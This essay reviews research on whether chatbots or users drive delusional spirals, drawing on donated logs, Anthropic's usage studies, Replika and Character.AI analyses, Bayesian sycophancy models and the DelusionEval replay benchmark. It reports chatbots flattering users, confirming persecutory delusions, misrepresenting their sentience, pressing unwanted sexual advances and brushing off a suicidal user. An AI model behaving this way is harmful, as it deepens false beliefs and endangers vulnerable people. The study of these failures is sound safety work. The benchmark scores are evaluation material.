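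Sociologists face the same problem when friends behave alike. *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* (Shalizi and Thomas, 2010) shows that observation alone generally can't separate influence from a hidden trait that led people to become friends. In its example, two friends, Ian and Joey, both jump off a bridge. Joey may have inspired Ian, they may have become friends because both like thrills, or the bridge may be collapsing. Restraining Joey would help stop Ian from jumping only in the first case.

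The contrast between a user's brief influence and a chatbot's lasting influence doesn't prove who influenced whom either. Shalizi and Thomas simulated a network in which nobody influenced anybody, and people's past behavior still predicted their friends' behavior, more strongly in one direction than the other. This can happen when the two sides differ systematically in the hidden trait and the trait's effect on behavior varies with its level. Users and chatbots don't choose each other the way friends do, but a hidden topic could play a similar role.

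### Better tests of the same logs

Researchers of earthquakes, crime and epidemics use related models called Hawkes processes, in which each event temporarily raises the rate of later ones. Mossel and Sridhar (2026), in *Detecting Mutual Excitations in Non-Stationary Hawkes Processes*, note that a burst of events may come from changing conditions rather than from one event triggering another. Their method lets the baseline rate change over time and looks at the order of events. If A triggers B, B should come shortly after A more often than shortly before it.

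In a chat, this would mean comparing how often a delusional reply directly follows a delusional user message with how often a delusional user message directly follows a delusional reply. If a slowly changing topic were the only reason delusional messages and replies occurred together, the two counts should be about equal. Influence in both directions can also make them equal, so Mossel and Sridhar count sequences of three events as well. Their proof assumes that conditions change smoothly, but a user can change the subject with one message.

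A more direct check would use replies that the user never saw. An investigator could have a model write a second reply to the same history and measure how well that reply predicts what the user wrote next. The unseen reply can't have influenced the user, so any predictive power must come from the topic and the rest of the shared history. If the real reply predicts much better, the difference is a reasonable first estimate of its influence. Shalizi and Thomas describe a similar comparison for friendships, using a third person who is just as similar but could not have had any influence.

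The paper's main finding, chatbot self-influence, most needs such a check. A topic that lasts for twenty messages would produce delusional replies throughout, which would look just like slowly fading influence. There is separate reason to expect some self-influence, since the model processes its own earlier replies each time it writes. Measuring that influence requires changing those replies while keeping the user's messages the same.

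### Labeling errors and long replies

Labeling errors could also create a false link from the chatbot to the user. For example, if the user alone drives the escalation, the labeling model might miss one of their delusional messages but correctly label the chatbot's reply, which mirrors it. When the user continues with the delusion, the labeled data contain a delusional reply followed by a delusional user message, with no earlier one from the user, so the chatbot appears to have started it.

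*Mitigating the effects of measurement noise on Granger causality* (Nalatore, Rangarajan and Ding, 2007) derives the same effect mathematically. When one series drives another, false influence in the reverse direction can appear only if the driver is measured with error. In one of the paper's simulations, heavy measurement error completely reversed the apparent direction. Errors in either series can also hide real influence, so poor labels don't always exaggerate the chatbot's role.

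Their calculations concern continuous measurements, so the effect could be much larger or smaller for yes-or-no labels. But the accuracy of the user labels matters for testing the echo account, and human raters had rejected some of the labels they checked. The same model also labeled both the user's and the chatbot's messages. If it mislabeled messages because of one conversation's odd vocabulary, the errors would cluster in that conversation and look like influence.

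The extra room for delusional text in the chatbots' longer replies could also raise the average for chatbot self-influence without making any single reply more influential. With the average parameters, an unbroken run of delusional messages builds up to about 4.0 log-odds of chatbot self-influence and 3.0 of user self-influence. Multiplying these by the share of all messages that endorsed a delusion (28.6% for chatbots and 15.3% for users) gives

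chatbot: 4.0 × 0.286 ≈ 1.14

user: 3.0 × 0.153 ≈ 0.46

These are close to the actual averages of 1.08 and 0.39. If the chatbots had endorsed delusions only as often as the users did, their figure would have been about 0.61. On this rough calculation, most of the gap between chatbot and user self-influence comes from how often chatbots endorsed delusions, and much less from how strongly each endorsement carried forward. Message length may explain part of the higher rate, but this isn't purely a measurement problem, because longer replies about a user's discovery also give the user more to read.

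### Doubts and corrections

The model classifies every message as either delusional or not, so a reply that explains why a theory is wrong counts the same as an ordinary reply about something unrelated. Neither adds to z, and the earlier influence fades. Allan Brooks's questions about whether any of it was real probably wouldn't have added to z either.

This limits what the estimates can show about who could have stopped a delusional spiral. It may also distort the half-lives. If some users recovered because a chatbot corrected them, the model would count the recovery as ordinary fading, and the effect of the chatbot's delusional replies would appear to wear off faster than it does.

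The model also resets all influence to zero at the start of each conversation, so a delusion that returns through saved memory or a pasted persona is treated as new. Because the labels don't measure how firmly a user believes something, the model can detect escalation only when endorsement becomes more frequent.

More frequent endorsement could still matter clinically. Mehta and colleagues cite a 2004 study in which 11% of healthy adults had more delusional ideas than the average patient in hospital with psychotic symptoms. The patients were, however, more preoccupied with their ideas, more convinced of them and more distressed by them. Mehta and colleagues suggest that a chatbot that keeps an idea going could increase preoccupation and conviction, and so turn a harmless odd belief into a harmful one. The logs fit the suggestion about preoccupation fairly well but offer little direct evidence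 about conviction.

### How far nineteen people can take the argument

The model allows the strength of each pathway to differ between participants, but it estimates a single decay rate per pathway for everyone. The two people who supplied almost half the messages may therefore have a large effect on the half-lives. Both ends of the 95% confidence interval for the decay rate of chatbot self-influence round to 0.27. The interval is this narrow because there are hundreds of thousands of messages, but another nineteen people might give a noticeably different rate.

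In an online summary, Mehta and colleagues describe the results as "consistent with feedback loops of delusion." That wording fits the evidence better than the paper's claim to have shown that people and chatbots can form such loops.

Even if the loop is real, the finding on chatbot self-influence mainly concerns who kept an idea going, since the user may still have introduced it. The finding also gives some reason to look beyond sycophancy, because a chatbot can sustain a delusion by staying consistent with its own earlier messages, even after the user stops asking for agreement.

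For this reason, Mehta and colleagues recommend testing whether a chatbot can recover after it has endorsed a delusion. Current tests usually present a chatbot with a simulated delusion-prone user and score its response. A chatbot could do well on such a test and still be unable to correct itself after one bad reply. With billions of messages a week, some bad replies will occur.

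## Large samples of ordinary conversations

The nineteen donated logs came from people who said a chatbot had harmed them, so measuring how often chatbots endorse delusions in everyday use requires a sample of ordinary conversations instead. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analyzed 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 on Claude.ai, the consumer service for Anthropic's Claude models.

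They were looking for what they call situational disempowerment. A conversation disempowers someone to the extent that it makes their beliefs less accurate, their value judgments less true to their own values, or their actions less consistent with those values. Transcripts rarely show a person's values or what they did after the chat, so the researchers mostly measured disempowerment potential. A conversation has this potential if it is of a kind that could have one of these effects, whether or not it did.

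| Disempowerment potential | What a severe case looks like | Frequency of severe cases |
|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | Claude confirms a delusional belief or supplies fabricated information | About 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgment distortion | The user systematically leaves moral judgments to Claude | About 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | The user hands over many decisions and actions in several areas of life | About 1 in 6,000 |

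One Claude model screened out conversations unlikely to be relevant, such as coding help, and a stronger one rated the rest from "none" to "severe." More than 95% of its ratings fell within one level of a human's. This test is lenient because it counts rating a moderate case as severe as agreement. Moderate reality distortion potential was about five times as common as severe, so if the model had rated one in twenty moderate cases as severe, about a quarter of its severe ratings would be wrong.

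The figure of 1 in 1,300 is therefore rough, but even if it is somewhat too high, the number of severe cases would be large. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 severe cases daily. The screening also removed conversations in which the user showed malicious intent, so the study provides little evidence about escalation toward violence.

Sharma and colleagues also rated four "amplifying factors" that they expected to make disempowerment more likely: treating Claude as an authority, emotional attachment to it, dependence on it, and vulnerability, such as a mental health crisis or isolation. Vulnerability was the factor most often rated severe, in about 1 in 300 conversations. In general, the more severe the factor, the more often a conversation had disempowerment potential and the more often it contained signs of an actual effect on the user.

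The correlation fits any of the three accounts. Troubled users may bring their troubles with them, as the echo account suggests. Vulnerable people may also be easier to influence, and a chatbot's flattery can lead to attachment and dependence.

### Do users give up control willingly?

In its own summary of the study, Anthropic writes that users "are not being passively manipulated." It says they ask questions such as "what should I do?" and "am I wrong?" and usually accept the answers. In Anthropic's view, people cede their judgment voluntarily, with "Claude obliging rather than redirecting." However, Anthropic does not hold users solely responsible. It also describes a feedback loop and calls reducing sycophancy necessary but not sufficient.

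The findings on false beliefs partly support this reading. In the roughly 7,200 conversations with moderate or severe reality distortion potential, users most often sought validation and then built on it. Claude usually contributed by agreeing with what they already believed, and rarely by inventing facts. In one group of conversations, about pseudoscience and medical conspiracy theories, Claude dropped its caution after users pushed back. These descriptions come from model-written summaries of whole groups of conversations, and Sharma and colleagues noticed that such summaries weren't always faithful to the transcripts.

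The finding that users ask for value judgments and actions is partly circular. The study defines both kinds of distortion potential by whether the user delegates the judgment or action to Claude, so a conversation in which Claude lectured someone who hadn't asked for its opinion would be unlikely to qualify. It is therefore unsurprising that nearly all users in the qualifying conversations were asking. The definition of reality distortion potential mostly concerns what Claude wrote, so users' behavior in those conversations is more informative. Most of those conversations also escalated, whereas the other two kinds more often stayed at a steady level.

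Asking a chatbot for its opinion is also different from asking it to agree. In one group of severe cases, users suspected that relatives, colleagues or intelligence services were targeting them, and they repeatedly asked Claude questions such as "am I crazy?" Claude replied with phrases such as "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN," and treated technical glitches and coincidences as proof. The users took each confirmation as further evidence, and their stories grew more elaborate.

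Like Allan Brooks, who kept asking ChatGPT whether his discovery was real, these users may have wanted agreement, or they may have had doubts. "Obliging" fairly describes Claude's response if they wanted agreement, but if they had doubts, they wanted an honest check and didn't get one.

Even a user who plainly wanted agreement might not have escalated without it, and logs cannot show how they would have responded to a skeptical reply. The study also treats each conversation separately, so it cannot establish whether a user who arrives with a fully formed story of persecution developed it alone or with help from Claude or another chatbot in earlier conversations. Some users who believed they had a cosmic mission cited other AI systems' answers as confirmation.

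It's also unclear how often the potential turned into harm. Signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief, such as "you've opened my eyes," appeared in 0.048% of all conversations, or about a tenth of those with moderate or severe reality distortion potential. This is probably an undercount, because people can act on a belief without telling Claude, although some may have held the belief before the conversation.

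Anthropic makes Claude and has an obvious interest in concluding that users hand over their judgment rather than that Claude takes it. Two of the study's four authors were at Anthropic, and Claude models did the rating. But Anthropic published results that are unflattering to Claude, and the researchers released their prompts so others could run the same analysis on other chatbots.

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) offers more direct evidence about pressure from users. Among about 38,000 conversations in which people asked what to do in their own lives, Claude was sycophantic in 9% overall, 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. It was sycophantic in 18% of conversations where the user pushed back, compared with 9% where the user didn't. Part of that gap comes from the scoring, which counted giving way when challenged as a sign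 of sycophancy, and that can only happen when the user pushes back. But pressure probably makes some difference too.

How far Claude gives in to a user's pressure depends on the model as well as on what the user asks for. Anthropic had newer Claude models continue real conversations in which earlier ones had been sycophantic. On relationship questions, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6.

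### Why approval says little about who led

Claude.ai users can give a reply a thumbs up or thumbs down, which also shares the conversation with Anthropic. Sharma and colleagues applied their classifiers to more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. For all three kinds of disempowerment potential, conversations rated moderate or severe by the classifiers received a higher share of thumbs up than average.

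Approval fell below average when users seemed to have acted on a distorted value judgment or sent a message that Claude had scripted, but it stayed above average when they had adopted a false belief and seemed to act on it.

Some of the fall comes from the method, because the signs that the researchers looked for included expressions of regret, such as one user's "I should have listened to my intuition." Another plausible reason for the difference is that someone who sends a scripted message to an ex-partner may get an angry answer within minutes, while someone who believes that strangers are following them may never see anything that proves them wrong.

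High approval ratings don't show whether the user or the chatbot led the conversation. Users may approve because they got what they came for, which would support Anthropic's reading, but users whom a chatbot has misled will also be pleased with it until they find out. The favorable ratings from people who adopted false beliefs suggest that this happens.

User ratings can still influence later models, as they did in April 2025 through OpenAI's thumbs-based reward signal. To see whether Anthropic's training might have a similar effect, Sharma and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 32 replies to each of 360 artificial prompts designed to invite disempowering answers. The replies rated highest by a preference model, which scores answers during training, were disempowering about as often as the rest, so in this small test the training signal neither encouraged nor discouraged such replies.

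Disempowerment potential also became more common in the rated conversations over the year, especially from about June 2025, shortly after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. But the increase took several months instead of appearing all at once with the release, and signs of vulnerability among the users rose too. The cause may be a change in the models or in which users left ratings.

### How rare spirals vanish in averages

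Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) covers 131,484 emotional or personal conversations, 2.9% of a larger sample from April 2025. Claude resisted something the user said or asked for in fewer than 10% of supportive conversations. To track how users' moods changed during a conversation, the study used a model to score the sentiment of their messages from −1 (very negative) to +1 (very positive). Users' last three messages were on average slightly more positive than their first three. Anthropic called the absence of clear negative spirals reassuring.

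The reassurance applies to the typical user, and that is not the person at risk. Suppose that 1,299 conversations each become more positive by 0.05 and one collapses by a full point. The average change is then

(1,299 × 0.05 − 1) / 1,300 ≈ 0.049

compared with 0.050 if the collapse had never happened. No one would notice the difference.

Anthropic knew that averages can hide such cases, so its *Appendix to “How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship”* (2025) gives the whole distribution of changes, which has a single peak near zero and few large swings. This is a much better check, and it counts against the idea that a sizable minority of conversations go badly wrong. But one case in 1,300 would add less than a tenth of a percentage point to one end of the chart, which is too little to see.

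The scoring could even count a delusional spiral as an improvement. Anthropic instructed the model to ignore the subject and rate only the emotion expressed, so "I feel such peace thinking about death" would count as positive. A manic user who grew more delighted with an imaginary discovery would appear to be improving. Anthropic also chose not to examine delusions or extreme use in this study. The sample contained little more than one conversation per user, so a decline over several weeks wouldn't appear in it.

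The sentiment figures can't show whether the user's or Claude's tone changed first, because they cover only the user's messages. Even the small average improvement may have little to do with Claude. Anthropic points out that people often begin by describing a problem and then discuss it in more neutral language.

Emotional use also varies widely between people. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), a joint project of OpenAI and MIT researchers, Phang, Lampe and colleagues searched more than 3 million conversations for emotional cues and found that a small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the strongest ones. In a 28-day trial with nearly 1,000 people, the effect of talking to ChatGPT by voice depended partly on the person's initial emotional state and on how long they used it. An average over all users would mostly describe people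 with little emotional involvement, so to find spirals, researchers need to look for extreme cases directly, as Sharma and colleagues did, and preferably follow the same people across conversations.

### Who moves first on companion apps

Companion apps such as Replika and Character.AI offer chatbots as friends or romantic partners, so emotion plays a much larger part in their conversations. For *Illusions of Intimacy* (2025), Chu, Gerard and colleagues collected more than 30,000 screenshots of such chats that users had posted on Reddit in 2022 and 2023. They used one model to extract the text and others to score each message for emotions and harmful content.

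The chatbots mirrored their users: when a user's message scored higher for an emotion, the reply tended to score higher too, most strongly for joy and love. Chu and colleagues' estimates only weakly support their conclusion that the chatbots also amplify emotion. The reply's joy score rose by only about a third as much as the user's, and its anger score by about a ninth as much, although errors in the scores would make these figures too low. The calculation also doesn't test how far users' emotions followed the chatbots'.

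The researchers checked whether the user or the chatbot was first to send a message that passed a set threshold. Users were first for seven of eight emotions. Chu and colleagues write that users "overwhelmingly initiate" harmful content, but the counts for users and chatbots are much closer than that phrase suggests.

| Content of the first extreme message | Users, turn 1 | Chatbots, turn 1 | Users, turns 2–4 | Chatbots, turns 2–4 |
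|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 48 | 14 | 116 | 56 |
| Sexual | 674 | 383 | 594 | 879 |
| Violence | 662 | 623 | 814 | 1,286 |
| Harassment | 827 | 679 | 1,120 | 1,660 |

Users were clearly ahead only on self-harm, which fits the suicide cases, where the user often already had the intent. On sexual content, users and chatbots were almost level over the four turns, and on violence and harassment the chatbots were ahead. The counts seem to include each party's first extreme message separately, in which case some of the chatbots' messages will be replies to the users'. The table is therefore compatible with users leading but doesn't establish that they do.

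A bigger problem is that turn 1 is only the first turn in a screenshot, not necessarily the first in the conversation. The typical screenshot contained five turns, and someone who wants to show a shocking reply will tend to start with the message that prompted it. Many people also posted to amuse others. Jokes and entertainment were the most common theme in the comments on harmful replies, so the sample probably contains a lot of deliberate provocation.

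The chatbots' responses don't depend so much on who started the escalation. Chu and colleagues had a model classify replies to users' extreme messages, and it labeled about 60–70% of the replies to sexual and violent messages as playing along. Outright or polite refusals were rare. The labels matched human judgments only 61% of the time, and much of the playing along was roleplay that the user had chosen. The chatbots played along far less with self-harm, although one replied "Goodbye" to a user who wrote of planning to end their life that night. Much of the difference between self-harm and the other topics came from incoherent or missing answers.

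### Four roles for the chatbot

*The Dark Side of AI Companionship* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) studied 35,390 excerpts of conversations with Replika, also from Reddit, and found harmful behavior by the chatbot in about 29% of them. It assigned the chatbot one of four roles, based on who initiated the behavior and how directly the chatbot took part.

| Role | Who initiates | What the chatbot does | Example from Replika |
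|---|---|---|---|
| Perpetrator | Chatbot | Carries out the harmful behavior itself | Tells a user, "You're a failure" |
| Instigator | Chatbot | Encourages the user toward it or makes it seem normal | Brings cocaine into a roleplay |
| Facilitator | User | Joins in or offers help | Offers to help a user who wants to drink heavily |
| Enabler | User | Endorses it or fails to object | Responds with enthusiasm when a user talks of jumping off a building |

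The first two roles are evidence against the view that chatbots only echo their users, since a chatbot that did so wouldn't insult someone who hadn't insulted it. The last two resemble Anthropic's description of Claude as obliging. That description can cover a wide range of behavior, since an enabler may stay silent or cheer the user on.

Zhang and colleagues don't report how many excerpts fall under each role, so their scheme doesn't show how often the chatbot started the harmful exchange. The roles are also easier to assign to a single act than to a whole conversation. In the roleplay with cocaine, Replika introduced the drug, the user made the scene more extreme by writing that they had overdosed and died, and Replika carried on with it. Zhang and colleagues describe harm as something that the user and the chatbot construct together.

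The clearest evidence of a chatbot acting against a user's wishes comes from sexual messages. The researchers counted 1,678 cases of sexual misconduct, mostly advances the user had rejected, but also sexual conversations involving minors. One user told Replika they weren't interested in sex, but it persisted. Mirroring doesn't explain this unless the user had encouraged Replika earlier, and a clear refusal in the context should have made the next advance less likely.

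All of these conversations took place before mid-March 2023, on an app that sold erotic roleplay as a premium feature, so they are weak evidence about current general-purpose chatbots. But they limit how far Anthropic's interpretation of its own users' behavior applies to other products, because many Replika users were telling the chatbot to stop, while users who ask Claude for a verdict on a partner are requesting its response.

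## A formal model of a rational user and an agreeable chatbot

A simulation lets researchers keep the user fixed and change only the chatbot, which they can't do with chat logs. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues did this in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*. Their simulated user is an ideal Bayesian, who weighs each new piece of evidence exactly as probability theory requires. If flattery can mislead even this user, a delusional spiral can happen without careless thinking.

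### One round of conversation

The user wants to settle a yes-or-no question, such as whether vaccines are dangerous. In this example vaccines are safe, but the user starts out undecided, with 50% confidence either way. Each round has four steps:

1. The user voices an opinion, drawn at random from their current belief. Someone who is 70% sure that vaccines are dangerous says so 70% of the time and says the opposite 30% of the time.
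2. The chatbot looks at two pieces of evidence, such as the day's headlines. Each has a 3/5 chance of pointing to the truth and a 2/5 chance of pointing to the falsehood.
3. The chatbot picks what to report. An impartial reply passes on one of the two headlines at random. A sycophantic reply gives whatever headline best supports the opinion the user has just voiced, even an invented one.
4. The user updates their belief, assuming that the reply was impartial.

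The sycophancy rate, π, is the chance that any given reply is sycophantic. Chandra and colleagues take a rough estimate of 50–70% from tests of real models. That may be too high for this purpose. Batista and Griffiths (2026) note in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* that models in those tests gave up a correct answer for a wrong one in only 14.7% of cases.

A catastrophic delusional spiral occurs if the user becomes at least 99% confident in the falsehood within 100 rounds. To see what that takes, it helps to work in odds. A headline pointing to the falsehood has a 3/5 chance of appearing if the falsehood is true and a 2/5 chance if it isn't, so each one multiplies the user's odds by

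(3/5) / (2/5) = 1.5

Each headline supporting the falsehood multiplies the user's odds in favor of it by 1.5, and each headline supporting the truth divides them by 1.5. An undecided user starts at odds of 1 to 1, and 99% confidence in the falsehood means odds of 99 to 1. Since 1.5¹¹ is about 86 and 1.5¹² is about 130, the user passes 99% once they have received 12 more headlines for the falsehood than against it.

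### How often the user ends up deluded

Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations for each value of π. An impartial chatbot almost never deluded the user, while a fully sycophantic one did so in half of the conversations. The table compares four chatbots talking to a user who doesn't suspect flattery. The 23% and 15% figures are calculated from the model's rules.

| Chatbot | Supports the falsehood when the user voices it | Supports the truth when the user voices it | Users deluded |
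|---|---|---|---|
| Always impartial | 40% | 60% | Under 1% |
| Always reports a random claim | 50% | 50% | About 23% |
| Always sycophantic, but truthful | 64% | 84% | About 15% |
| Always sycophantic, free to invent | 100% | 100% | 50% |

Comparison with the chatbot that makes random errors shows how much of the damage comes from bad information alone. Its errors don't depend on what the user said, so a user who starts to believe the falsehood is no more likely to get support for it. With the sycophantic chatbot, each confirmation makes the next more likely. After one confirmation, the user is 60% sure of the falsehood and voices it 60% of the time. After five in a row, the user is 88% sure, and the chatbot will confirm the falsehood 88% of the time.

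Chandra and colleagues found significantly more spirals than with an impartial chatbot even at π = 0.1. By the model's rules, about 31% of users end up deluded at π = 0.5. In *The Sycophancy Externality*, Konigsberg (2026) rebuilt the model with 50-round conversations and found a rate of 44.5% at π = 0.8.

### Truthful chatbots and wary users

Preventing a chatbot from inventing evidence helps because the chatbot can't always find a true headline that supports the falsehood. In 36% of rounds, both headlines point to the truth. In the other 64%, at least one supports the falsehood, so the chatbot can report it. An impartial chatbot would report such a headline in only 40% of rounds. Suppose one headline says that a study found no link between vaccines and autism, and the other says that a child had a severe allergic reaction. A truthful sycophant tells a worried user only about the child.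 The headline is accurate, but the user mistakenly treats it as a random sample of the news.

Warning the user helps more. In another version of the model, the user knows that the chatbot may flatter but not how often, and has to infer both π and the truth from its replies. If the chatbot is very sycophantic, the user learns to ignore it because it agrees with everything, and their belief stays near 50%. A moderately sycophantic chatbot is harder to deal with because many of its replies are honest. The user is right to give them some weight, but an unlucky run of flattering replies can still raise their belief to 99%. Spirals were significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot when π was between 0.1 and 0.5, and became less common from 0.6 upward.

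Chandra and colleagues compare this to Bayesian persuasion, a result in economics in which a prosecutor can raise the conviction rate even though the judge knows the prosecutor's strategy. But Konigsberg found that fewer than 0.2% of wary users became deluded at any value of π. Chandra and colleagues answer this kind of point by citing a remark by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that 0.1% of a billion users is still a million people. However, they chose the model's settings arbitrarily, so its percentages can't be converted into numbers of people.

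Combining the two remedies also failed to prevent some spirals. A truthful but sycophantic chatbot misled wary users more often than one that could invent evidence, probably because it sometimes had to disagree and so seemed more honest. Real users may also do worse than the wary user in the model. Allan Brooks and Eugene Torres both came to suspect that ChatGPT was flattering them, but their delusions continued.

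### What the model implies about direction

The chatbot in this model supports whichever opinion the user has just voiced, whether true or false, and does not aim to convince the user of anything. At π = 1, the users who don't end up deluded become as confident in the truth as the deluded users are in the falsehood, and their reasons are equally bad.

When the chatbot is fully sycophantic, the user's early opinions largely determine what they end up believing. Under the model's rules, the user's first opinion matches their final belief about 74% of the time. Once one side is three confirmations ahead, the user ends up believing it about 97% of the time. Chandra and colleagues write that such a chatbot deludes the user according to the opinion they first expressed, which is slightly too strong because the user can still voice the opposite view in the next round.

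The echo account is therefore right that the content comes from the user, but the chatbot still affects the outcome. The same user almost always avoids the falsehood when the chatbot is impartial, so a chatbot can be the reason a user ends up deluded even if it follows the user in every sycophantic reply.

The user's behavior also matters, and the model probably understates its effect because the modeled user never seeks agreement. Suppose a user voices the falsehood in every round, whatever they currently believe. At π = 0.5, half the replies confirm it automatically and 40% of the impartial replies also support it, so 70% of all replies confirm it. The user gains about four net confirmations every ten rounds and passes 99% confidence in the falsehood after about 30 rounds. Almost all such users end up deluded, compared with 31% of users who voice their actual beliefs. With an impartial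 chatbot, though, only 40% of replies would support the falsehood, and the same insistence would not strengthen the user's belief in it.

Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, build this dependence on both parties into a single number. The strength of their feedback loop is

a = aₑ · a_f

where aₑ is how strongly the chatbot echoes the user and a_f is how much the user likes flattery. If the user has no initial leaning, the loop takes over once a exceeds 2r, where r is the rate at which the user would switch between the two views without a chatbot. Beyond that point, a slight tilt grows into a lasting conviction. With r = 0.5, an echo of 0.8 and a liking for flattery of 1.5 give a strength of 1.2, which is above the threshold of 1. Reducing the liking for flattery to 1 brings the strength down to 0.8, and so would reducing the echo to about 0.53.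 Ghosh and colleagues assumed that the two factors multiply, so this illustrates shared responsibility without providing evidence for it.

### What the model leaves out

The outcome depends heavily on the user's initial belief. At π = 0.8, a user who begins 50% confident in the falsehood ends up deluded about 44% of the time. This falls to about 10% for a user who begins at 31%, and to only 0.2% for one who begins at 12%, because that user mostly voices the truth and the chatbot mostly confirms it. Few people start out even 12% sure that they can fly or that they have overturned physics. The model therefore better explains how someone becomes certain about an open question than how they come to believe something outlandish. A real spiral may lead to an outlandish belief through a series of claims, each slightly bolder than the last, but the model contains only one claim.

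The chatbot in the model also has no memory. Its reply depends only on the user's latest opinion and the latest evidence, so the model leaves out the influence of a chatbot's own earlier replies, which Mehta and colleagues found in the donated logs. A spiral can therefore occur without this self-influence, but a chatbot that also tried to stay consistent with itself could be worse.

The simulated user has no emotional stake in the answer. A person who wants to be a genius may give praise more weight than criticism, or stop asking once they hear what they like. The simulated user also cannot become ill. The forum post *A Simple Model of AI “Psychosis”* offers an informal account based on the symptoms of mania. Flattery raises a person's mood and self-esteem, and the urge to send one more message keeps them from sleeping, which can itself contribute to mania. In this account, the chatbot can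 do harm regardless of the evidence it gives the user. The two patients whose psychiatrists read their chats fit this account, since both had slept very little.

The formal model also leaves out the user's outside contacts. *Teacher Knows It Best* (Ghosh et al., 2026) puts many chatbot users into a social network and adds a few well-connected people who learn the truth. Those few can correct a delusion across the whole network. But this network model assumes that they are unaffected by everyone else's opinions and that the others conform to their neighbors, so the result is weak evidence about someone who has stopped listening to their family.

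Konigsberg looks at how the user influences the next person they talk to. After ten rounds of conversation with someone who had used a fully sycophantic chatbot, a listener was 11.4 percentage points less confident in the truth than if the chatbot had been impartial. The effect was about 85–95% as large when the user was wary as when they were unsuspecting. Restricting the chatbot to true statements cut the effect by about 85%.

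Konigsberg's explanation, that wary users' moderate, reasonable-sounding views don't put a listener on guard, can't be right because the listener in the model never discounts anyone. A simpler explanation is that a wary user who ignores a sycophantic chatbot stays near 50% confidence in the truth, while unsuspecting users become certain of either the truth or the falsehood, which also averages 50%. Both groups therefore give listeners about the same evidence on average. Much of what wary users pass on is uncertainty that an honest chatbot would have resolved, which is much less worrying than a delusion.

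### Other models of belief loops

Batista and Griffiths reach a similar result in a different way. Their chatbot makes up examples that fit the user's hypothesis, and the user mistakes them for new evidence. Suppose the original evidence gives a false hypothesis a 30% chance. After talking to the chatbot, users still give it a 30% chance on average, but about 30% of them move toward certainty that it is true, and the rest move toward certainty in the alternative. Batista and Griffiths also report an experiment in which an ordinary chatbot raised people's confidence without helping them find the right answer.

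In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), Conlon and Schwardmann describe a more reassuring model, in which users who know how much a chatbot flatters correct for it, so flattery misleads them only when it exceeds what they expect. Their experiment fits this fairly well, since advice from a sycophantic chatbot brought people with opposite leanings closer together. The wary user in Chandra and colleagues' model has a harder task, because they have to learn how much the chatbot flatters from the same replies that may be misleading them.

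All of these models take the chatbot's sycophancy as given, but users may help produce it. Ghosh and colleagues describe an extension by Gallacher in which the chatbot becomes more sycophantic as the user becomes more satisfied, which speeds up the spiral. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (2026) shows that flattery can arise even if nobody rewards agreement. If users mostly check answers that surprise them, a company that wants its model to look reliable benefits from answers close to what users already think. Removing the reward for agreement from training wouldn't remove that incentive.

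Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, model a slower loop that runs through training. One AI learns from many users, and each user treats its answers as independent evidence, although those answers partly reflect the user's own views. Users therefore count their own opinions twice, and the AI then learns from their inflated confidence. The group settles permanently on a false belief if

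(N − 1) · λ₁ · λ₂ > 1

where N is the number of users plus the AI, λ₁ is how much the AI trusts each user and λ₂ is how much each user trusts the AI. A value of 1 means trusting the other's belief as much as one's own. With 100 users, it is enough for both values to be slightly above 0.1.

With a single user, the product λ₁ · λ₂ must exceed 1, so at least one party must trust the other more than itself. A sycophantic chatbot that defers heavily to its user could meet this condition even if the user is somewhat skeptical of it. In larger groups, people tend to trust a collective view less. Qiu and colleagues also list fact-checking and knowledge that the AI gains independently of its users as forces against lock-in, but they leave open how strong these forces are.

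## Testing models on recorded and simulated users

A real person can't have the same conversation twice, but researchers can approximate this with a replay test. They give a different model the recorded history of a real conversation and score its reply. The user's words stay fixed and only the model changes, so any consistent difference between the replies must come from the models.

In one example from Moore and colleagues, a user reminded the chatbot of a promise to make it feel things. Given the same history, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini replied that it had no feelings in the human sense, while the larger GPT-5.4 said the user had made it feel "what it means to be the one who is reset." A single pair of replies could differ by chance, so a replay test needs many histories.

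### Replaying the donated logs

Moore and colleagues built DelusionEval, a replay test, from eighteen of the donated logs. It contains 589 histories, most just under 20 messages long. At each user message, the tested model receives the history up to that point and writes a reply, which GPT-5.1 scores for one of 16 behaviors. The test then replaces that reply with the one the user actually received. Even if a model answers the third message soberly, its context for the fourth still contains the original chatbot's enthusiastic reply.

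Four of the behaviors count as delusional: endorsing a delusion, using metaphysical themes, misrepresenting the chatbot's sentience and misrepresenting its abilities. The original replies showed them 86.2% of the time. When rerun on the same histories, GPT-4o showed them 50.3% of the time and GPT-5.4 only 15.6%. Grok 4.20 came closest to the original replies, at 70.0%. The table gives rates for some of the individual behaviors, each measured on histories chosen for that behavior.

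| Who wrote the replies | Endorses a delusion | Metaphysical themes | Misrepresents its sentience | Discourages self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original chatbots | 85.4% | 92.6% | 81.1% | 28.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.3% | 85.3% | 66.2% | 37.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.8% | 85.7% | 56.3% | 25.4% |
| GPT-4o | 36.7% | 80.6% | 45.4% | 30.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 18.5% | 65.0% | 18.1% | 16.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3% | 51.8% | 27.3% | 47.4% |
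| Qwen3.5-9B | 9.0% | 20.8% | 10.9% | 5.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2% | 41.1% | 13.9% | 70.0% |

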